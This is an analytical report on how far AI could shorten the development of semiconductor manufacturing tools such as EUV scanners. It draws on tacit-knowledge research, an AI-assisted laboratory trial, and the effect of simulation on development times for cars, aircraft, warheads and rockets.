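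An AI system that had read every drawing of a scanner might be in a position like the Soviet team's, able to rule out some approaches early but with many practical problems still to solve. An AI system working inside ASML could also ask the people who built the machine. China's hiring of former ASML engineers suggests that its programme also expected to need more than parts and drawings.

### What engineers could write down but have not

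Some hands-on knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has thought to record it. Suppose a field engineer has learned that a sensor gives false readings for an hour after someone opens the vacuum chamber. The manual doesn't mention this, but she waits out of habit. An AI system could learn this by interviewing her, or by finding in the service records that engineers who wait an hour repeat fewer adjustments.

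Interviews would miss some habits because people, like the TEA laser's developers, often don't know which of their habits matter. Comparing records doesn't require them to know, but ASML ships only tens of EUV machines a year and every installation differs in many ways, so the effect of one habit would be hard to isolate. The AI system could also test a habit directly by asking engineers to skip the wait on one machine and keep it on another. This would cost little if the wait affects only a sensor reading, but it would be very expensive if skipping the wait might damage a mirror.

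Toolmakers could make it easier for AI systems to acquire hands-on knowledge by recording more of what goes wrong. Collins proposes that scientists report how many attempts an experiment took before it first worked, and how hard it remained afterwards. Reports on prototypes could include the same information. But engineers might be reluctant to supply it if they expected an AI system to replace them.

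Machines may be able to learn judgement that the textbook failed to capture, because they do not need written rules. Neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples, although nobody can say exactly how people do it. A network could in principle learn a designer's judgement from many designs and their test results. However, toolmakers build only a few prototypes of each machine, so there are few results to learn from.

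Collins later argued that an important part of tacit knowledge lies in a community rather than in any one person, according to a review by Taber (2013). In the American weapons laboratories, for example, senior designers reviewed every design before it went into production. An AI system that interviewed engineers one at a time could miss what they work out together, so it would also need access to their design reviews.

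### Private logs and drawings

Other knowledge is already recorded, but only one company can read it. Zeiss presumably has records of how it polished and coated each mirror and what its instruments measured afterwards. These records would suit machine learning because each round of polishing links an action to a result. If 1,000 mirrors a year each went through 20 rounds, Zeiss would collect 20,000 examples. Opticians made much of their progress on EUV mirrors by improving their measuring instruments, which suggests that better measurements can replace some of the polisher's feel.

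ASML already has a lot of machine data, and its work with Mistral is meant to use it. But a single fault can involve several companies, each of which guards its records. If a scanner's overlay drifts, the cause might be a mirror from Zeiss, a stage from ASML or something in the chipmaker's own process.

The laboratories that Collins visited let competitors look around and answered their questions, but kept secrets by not volunteering anything, so visitors learned only what they already knew to ask about. An AI system would face the same obstacle if suppliers agreed only to answer its queries. Full access would reveal more, but a supplier might lose bargaining power once its customer had its know-how. Zeiss, as the only maker of EUV optics, has a lot of bargaining power to lose.

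One British government laboratory did help the others freely, because it was so far ahead that it had little to fear from them. ASML may be in a similar position with its smaller suppliers, and could offer to keep their data in a system their rivals could not see. Chipmakers would be harder to persuade, since ASML also sells to their competitors.

Old records are also hard to interpret without the people who made them. According to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005), after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its laboratories had to make sense of data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. Toolmakers that want AI systems to learn from their logs would benefit from starting while the engineers who wrote the logs can still explain the entries.

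### Skill in the hands and eyes

Physical skill is the hardest kind of hands-on knowledge to collect as data. Cameras worn by technicians would record what the technicians do and in what order, but not how hard they press or what they feel when a seal seats properly. Tools with force sensors could capture some of this. A robot would still have to learn to reproduce the movements, probably through many attempts, and would need somewhere other than a working scanner to practise.

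Where motors can move a mirror and sensors can measure the resulting image, an AI system could practise alignment by trying thousands of small adjustments. Computer-controlled machines can also do much of the fine polishing of a mirror. Field service is much harder for machines because technicians work in cramped spaces and do many different jobs, some of them rarely.

Judging by eye falls somewhere in between. At one point in making a nuclear warhead, technicians had to judge by eye whether they had removed all the oxide from a metal surface. Engineers tried several instruments and found none as good, according to MacKenzie. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and a camera might now do the job if someone had labelled enough pictures of good and bad surfaces.

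As long as people still do the physical work, the AI system needs to guide those who have the hands-on skill and help others learn it, but doesn't need the skill itself.

### A trial of AI as a laboratory guide

The best available test of this comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Everyone could search the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

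The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing, so it can't rule out a useful benefit.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74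 to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn manual techniques better from watching a demonstration than from reading text. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. In the DNA task, they often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. The AI group sent in its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things.

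An experienced engineer would probably spot more of these mistakes and so might get more out of the same model, but she would also have less to learn about handling the equipment. The trial included no experts, and its participants were more like newly hired service technicians, so it does not show which effect is larger.

The trial's models are also more than a year old. Participants typed questions and could upload photos, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded any. The doubling of productivity that Davidson and Hadshar assume relies instead on live advice through cameras. The trial measured success rates rather than productivity, but its estimate is compatible with either a doubling or no gain.

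### Skills that do not exist yet

Nobody starts out with hands-on knowledge of a new type of machine. The developers of the TEA laser added a row of wires to disturb the electric field, and the laser improved for a reason they had not foreseen. Engineers building a successor to EUV would have to make many such discoveries. An AI system could not learn these from old records and would have to observe the prototype running, as the engineers do.

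AI could have a larger advantage in passing on what the first team learns. Weapons designers needed five to ten years of training. A toolmaker that wants to run several prototypes at once, or install a new model at several fabs, soon runs out of people who know the machine. An AI system that had followed every repair on the first prototype could advise the technicians on all the other machines from the first day. The technicians would still have to practise the movements, but they would not have to wait for one of the few experts to visit.

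## What simulation and AI did to development times in other industries

Other industries replaced some physical tests with simulation long before anyone proposed letting AI run development, so they offer evidence of how better software affects a whole development cycle. Chinese carmakers now bring out a new model in about half the time their older rivals need, but simulation explains only part of the difference. Boeing designed its 777 airliner entirely on computers, yet the plane took slightly longer to get into service than the 767 had a decade earlier.

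### Crashing cars on a computer

A crash simulation divides a car's body into many small pieces and calculates how each one bends or tears. *Virtual product development* (Selvam, 2016) compares this with crashing a prototype, using figures from a European carmaker. Designing, building, crashing and analysing a prototype took three to seven months and cost about $300,000. A simulated round took from two and a half days to about six weeks, depending on how much of the car had changed, and cost about $5,000.

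The engineers simulated 91 versions of one design, then built two prototypes to check the result. The final design did 30% better in side impacts. With prototypes alone, 91 rounds of three months each would have taken almost 23 years, so no company would have tried it. Simulation made the car safer, but it is harder to say whether the car arrived sooner.

Cheap tests also let engineers check things they would otherwise have taken for granted. In earlier crashes, a small section at the foot of the post between the front and rear doors had tended to fold, and everyone assumed that adding metal there would help. One team member insisted on simulating it, and the stronger post protected passengers less well. The team then rechecked every other part of the body that it had reinforced.

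Another carmaker in Selvam's thesis had to develop a car with two prototypes because its parent company was cutting costs. It had previously built five generations of prototypes for each model and had to order each generation long before it finished testing the one before, so many fixes came too late for the next cars. With simulation, engineers always worked on the latest design. One phase of testing shrank from six months to eight weeks, and the company developed the car faster than any of its earlier models. The engineers still tested some parts on modified older cars, and they needed experienced test drivers to help translate impressions, such as how a closing door feels, into numbers a computer could predict.

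### Why the best software did not make the fastest carmakers

*Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on 72 car projects between 1980 and 1999. The companies with the best software were not the fastest, which suggests that simulation was not the main reason for short development times. In the 1980s, Japanese carmakers were about a year faster than Western ones. The researchers attributed this to how the Japanese companies organised work, including overlapping stages, close ties with suppliers and powerful project managers. Western companies copied these methods and narrowed the gap, but by the late 1990s it had widened again, even though Western engineers by then had more advanced design software and more detailed crash models.

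The number of prototypes per project did not fall significantly over the period. Some managers paid for more simulations, then found that their engineers were building extra prototypes to check them. Sometimes the checks were justified because the simulations were poor.

Japanese companies ran their first crash simulations within months of starting on a car's layout, while their competitors started months later. The early models were probably crude, but they exposed problems while the design was still cheap to change. Thomke and Fujimoto (2000), in *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, call this front-loading. In a field study, they found that Toyota had deliberately moved the discovery and solution of problems to earlier stages. They also recommend "postmortems", written records of what went wrong on each project, so that the next team doesn't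 repeat it.

Fujimoto (1997), in *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving*, reports that some Japanese carmakers cut engineering time from about 30 months to about 20 in the mid-1990s, with front-loading (solving problems earlier) as a key method. That is a useful reduction of about a third, but far short of a several-fold one.

Selvam cites a survey of 270 American companies that supports the same conclusion. The companies that most often met their targets for cost, quality and launch dates needed three generations of prototypes, compared with 4.6 for average companies, and launched their most complex products 158 days sooner. All of these top companies used simulation during design, but so did 90% of the average ones, so having the software clearly wasn't enough to get these results.

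These studies suggest that a rough simulation in the first year may save a toolmaker more time than an accurate one in the fifth. AI could help by letting engineers run rough simulations before specialists have time to build accurate ones. It could also search every old postmortem for faults that might recur.

### Chinese cars in 18 to 24 months

Chinese carmakers have since cut development times much further. They can develop a new or redesigned model in as little as 18 months, less than half the traditional time, according to Mwanaspoti's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla in the dust*, a reprint of a 2025 Reuters investigation. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* puts development time at about 24 months for the new Chinese electric-car makers and 40 to 50 for older companies, and estimates how much each of the new companies' methods saves.

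| Method | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More virtual testing and fewer prototypes | 9–11 |
| Developing the car's software separately and updating it after sale | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house and working closely with other suppliers | 3–4 |
| Simpler factory tooling, started earlier | 1–4 |
| Fewer models and more reused parts | 1–3 |
| Faster decisions and closer tracking of projects | 1–3 |

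The estimated savings add up to 18 to 35 months, but the gap they are supposed to explain is only 16 to 26 months, so some of them probably overlap. Virtual testing accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the total, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses. The estimates come from company announcements, outside data and expert interviews, and nobody measured the savings by changing one method at a time.

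McKinsey's list also leaves out two things, one of which is working hours. An engineer at Chery, a Chinese carmaker, told Reuters that employees in the industry often work six 12-hour days a week. Work that takes 100 weeks at 40 hours a week takes 56 weeks at 72. Zeekr, another Chinese brand, passes work between China and Sweden at the end of each day, so development can continue for up to 20 hours without a break. This suggests that carmakers had plenty of work on the critical path that went faster when people spent more hours on it. That supports the proponents of AI-directed engineering, who expect a large gain from AI systems that never stop working.

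The other is the risk that companies accept. John Paul MacDuffie, a professor at the Wharton School who has studied Chinese production methods, attributes much of the speed to companies "beginning production before validation is complete" and overlapping the stages of development. Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark*, which quotes him, also reports that the dependability of cars sold in China fell for the second year running in J.D. Power's annual survey. J.D. Power named inadequate validation as one cause. Toyota, by contrast, typically builds six versions of a prototype and drives them for tens of thousands of miles.

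Chinese cars have nevertheless earned top marks in European crash tests. Engineers can simulate crashes well, and outside testers check crashworthiness before or soon after a car goes on sale. Dependability becomes apparent only over years of use, and the shortcuts seem to have reduced it. A toolmaker that copied the Chinese approach might produce a scanner that met its overlay specification on time and then broke down too often.

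But some of the tests that Chinese companies skip are a waste of time. A former Volkswagen supplier told Reuters that when he changed the colour of the trees in a navigation system, the change required 75,000 kilometres of test driving because the software was for three markets.

### Two aircraft designed on computers

Boeing launched the 777 in October 1990 and designed all of it in three-dimensional software. Engineers could see on screen where a pipe ran through a beam, so Boeing did without the usual full-size mock-up of the whole aircraft. It also put designers, factory staff, suppliers and airlines together in more than 200 teams. Boeing had hoped to halve late changes and errors, and said it did better than that.

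The 777 entered service in June 1995 after 56 months of development, compared with about 50 for the 767. Both spent roughly a year in flight testing. The 777 was larger and met a stricter requirement, since Boeing wanted approval for long flights over water from its first day in service. But the software mainly reduced rework, and Boeing still flew nine test aircraft and bent a wing until it snapped. The wing broke at 154% of the highest load Boeing expected in service, just above the required 150%, so the structural calculations were very good. Wear was harder to predict. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its 777s off transatlantic routes because engine gearbox bearings were wearing out.

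The T-7A Red Hawk, a training jet that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab, is a more recent example. Airforce Technology's *US Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk trainer aircraft for production* describes it as the first US Air Force aircraft to be fully designed and built with digital methods. Boeing said that the jet took 36 months to go from design to first flight, in December 2016. The Air Force chose it in September 2018 and planned to have it in service by 2024. It had still not entered service in November 2026, and *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reports that it could formally do so in 2027, more than ten years after its first flight.

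The programme had problems with its ejection seat, flight-control software and supply chain, and Boeing's losses had passed $1.8 billion by 2025, according to Military Times' *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production* (2026). The early start was also less useful than it seemed. Aviation Week reports that data from the first prototypes' flights cannot count as formal test data because the later aircraft differ too much from the prototypes. Toolmakers could face the same problem if they used AI to build a first prototype quickly and then redesigned it for production.

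Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office found that the decision to start full-rate production of the T-7A jet had slipped by two years, from January 2027 to January 2029. According to MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029*, they blamed extra engineering analysis, software that was taking longer than planned, and a lack of flyable jets caused by shortages of maintenance staff and spare parts. AI might well have helped with the analysis and the software, but the missing spare parts would still have kept the jets on the ground.

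### Warheads without test explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Its weapons laboratories have maintained the remaining warheads since then without exploding one. They take some apart every year to look for signs of ageing, and they simulate how any change would affect the explosion. Designers check the simulation programs against measurements from the old tests. They also run new experiments on parts of the problem, such as x-raying an imploding shell made of a substitute metal.

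Simulation has probably replaced full-scale tests more completely for nuclear warheads than for anything else, but it works because the warheads stay close to designs that engineers have already tested. No warhead with a newly designed nuclear explosive package has entered service since 1992. In chipmaking, too, simulation should help most with new versions of existing machines.

The laboratories also learned how unreliable their programs could be outside the range of past tests. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, opened in 2009 to squeeze hydrogen capsules until they released more fusion energy than the laser delivered. Simulations suggested that it would succeed by 2012, but it first did so in December 2022. Programs of the same family predict the light from tin plasma in an EUV source.

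Simulation did not make warhead programmes quick either. Engineers started full development of the B61-12, a modernised version of an old bomb, in 2012 and finished the first production unit in November 2021, about four years later than first planned. Part of the delay came from ordinary capacitors, which had passed early tests before stress tests raised doubts about whether they would last 30 years.

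### Breaking rockets to learn faster

SpaceX, the American rocket company, took the opposite approach with Starship, its largest rocket. Between December 2020 and March 2021 it launched four prototypes of the upper stage to an altitude of around ten kilometres and lost all of them, one several minutes after it had landed. A fifth landed intact in May. The flights were about five weeks apart on average, and SpaceX could fly that often only because it was building several prototypes at once. It scrapped three unfinished ones after the design had changed. A company with enough money can build in parallel like this, but it has to pay for the hardware it discards.

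Starship first flew with both stages in April 2023, less than four years after the first short hops of a steel test vehicle. NASA's Space Launch System, which reuses Space Shuttle engines, first flew twelve years after its authorisation in 2010, though that flight succeeded. But Starship has taken longer than SpaceX promised. In 2019 the company's founder, Elon Musk, thought it could reach orbit within six months, but by the end of 2025 it had made eleven test flights without delivering a working satellite.

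SpaceX moved more slowly when a failure could kill someone. NASA hired it in September 2014 to carry astronauts, hoping for flights by 2017. The first crew flew in May 2020, even though the capsule was based on one that had carried cargo since 2012.

Rockets also suit this approach because most of their faults appear within minutes. A toolmaker could break etch chambers or light sources on purpose to find out how much power they can take, but that would not quickly reveal that tin will ruin a mirror after three months.

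### Where AI has shortened a hardware programme

Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are very scarce. No company appears to have published how long comparable hardware programmes took with and without AI. Zeekr uses AI to search 20 years of designs from its parent company, Geely, for parts that engineers can reuse, and McKinsey says Chinese carmakers use generative AI to track projects. Neither source separates the time saved by AI from the time saved by the companies' other practices.

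Other examples concern a single task. BMW Group (2026) announced in July that it was working with Mistral, ASML's AI partner, on models that analyse simulated crashes. BMW runs thousands of these simulations a week and has stored more than a petabyte of results. It hopes to find patterns sooner and make better design decisions, but it has not reported any time saved.

In the shortest simulated rounds, by Selvam's figures, the computer run took a day and the analysis took another. If AI made both almost instant, 91 such rounds would take about 180 fewer days, provided the engineers ran them one after another. The saving would be smaller at BMW, which runs many rounds at once.

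The best evidence that machine learning can improve a physics simulation comes from the National Ignition Facility. Researchers there trained a model on simulations and corrected it with measurements from earlier shots. Before the successful shot of December 2022, the model predicted a more than 70% chance of success. This was an improvement on the simulations, which had been too optimistic for a decade, but the corrections depended on data from the earlier failures.

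The lack of published cases is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do. A car that entered development in early 2025 on a two-year schedule would not go on sale until 2027, and aircraft and chipmaking tools take longer to develop.

### How chipmaking tools compare

The industries differ in how well engineers can calculate the physics, what a prototype costs, how much failure they can tolerate and who has to approve the product.

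| Product | Known physics | Cost of a prototype | Tolerance for failure | Outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Good for crashes, weaker for wear | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Moderate, since software fixes can follow the sale | Government approval |
| Aircraft | Good for structures, weaker in extreme manoeuvres | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Very low | Aviation authority or air force |
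| Nuclear warheads | Reliable only near tested designs | Full tests have stopped | Very low | Laboratories report to the government every year |
| Rockets without crew | Good for structures, weaker for engines and re-entry | Low for a rocket if built in series | High | Licence to protect the public |
| EUV scanners | Good for optics, weaker for plasma and contamination | At least €160 million to build a High-NA machine, which sells for about €350 million | High in the laboratory, low in a fab | None by law, but each chipmaker qualifies the machine |
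| Etching and deposition machines | Weak for plasma and surfaces | Millions of dollars | High in the laboratory, low in a fab | None by law, but each chipmaker qualifies the machine |

Scanners resemble aircraft in cost. Engineers can calculate how a scanner's mirrors and stages will behave about as well as they can for car bodies, but its light source is more like a fusion experiment. Etching machines are closer to rockets, because their physics is difficult but a company can afford to break prototypes. AI would therefore probably help with a scanner's mechanical parts by improving simulation, and with etchers by helping engineers learn more from many physical tests.

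Toolmakers have an advantage over carmakers and aircraft makers in certification, because no law specifies what evidence a chipmaker must demand. Car regulators have only begun to accept simulation in place of physical tests. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) reports that the German motor transport authority now recognises BMW's simulations as equivalent to certain crash tests, after an audit by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. BMW had been checking its simulations against physical crashes for about twenty years. A chipmaker could accept simulated evidence as soon as it trusted the toolmaker's models, but it would first want to see those models predict the behaviour of machines it already owns.
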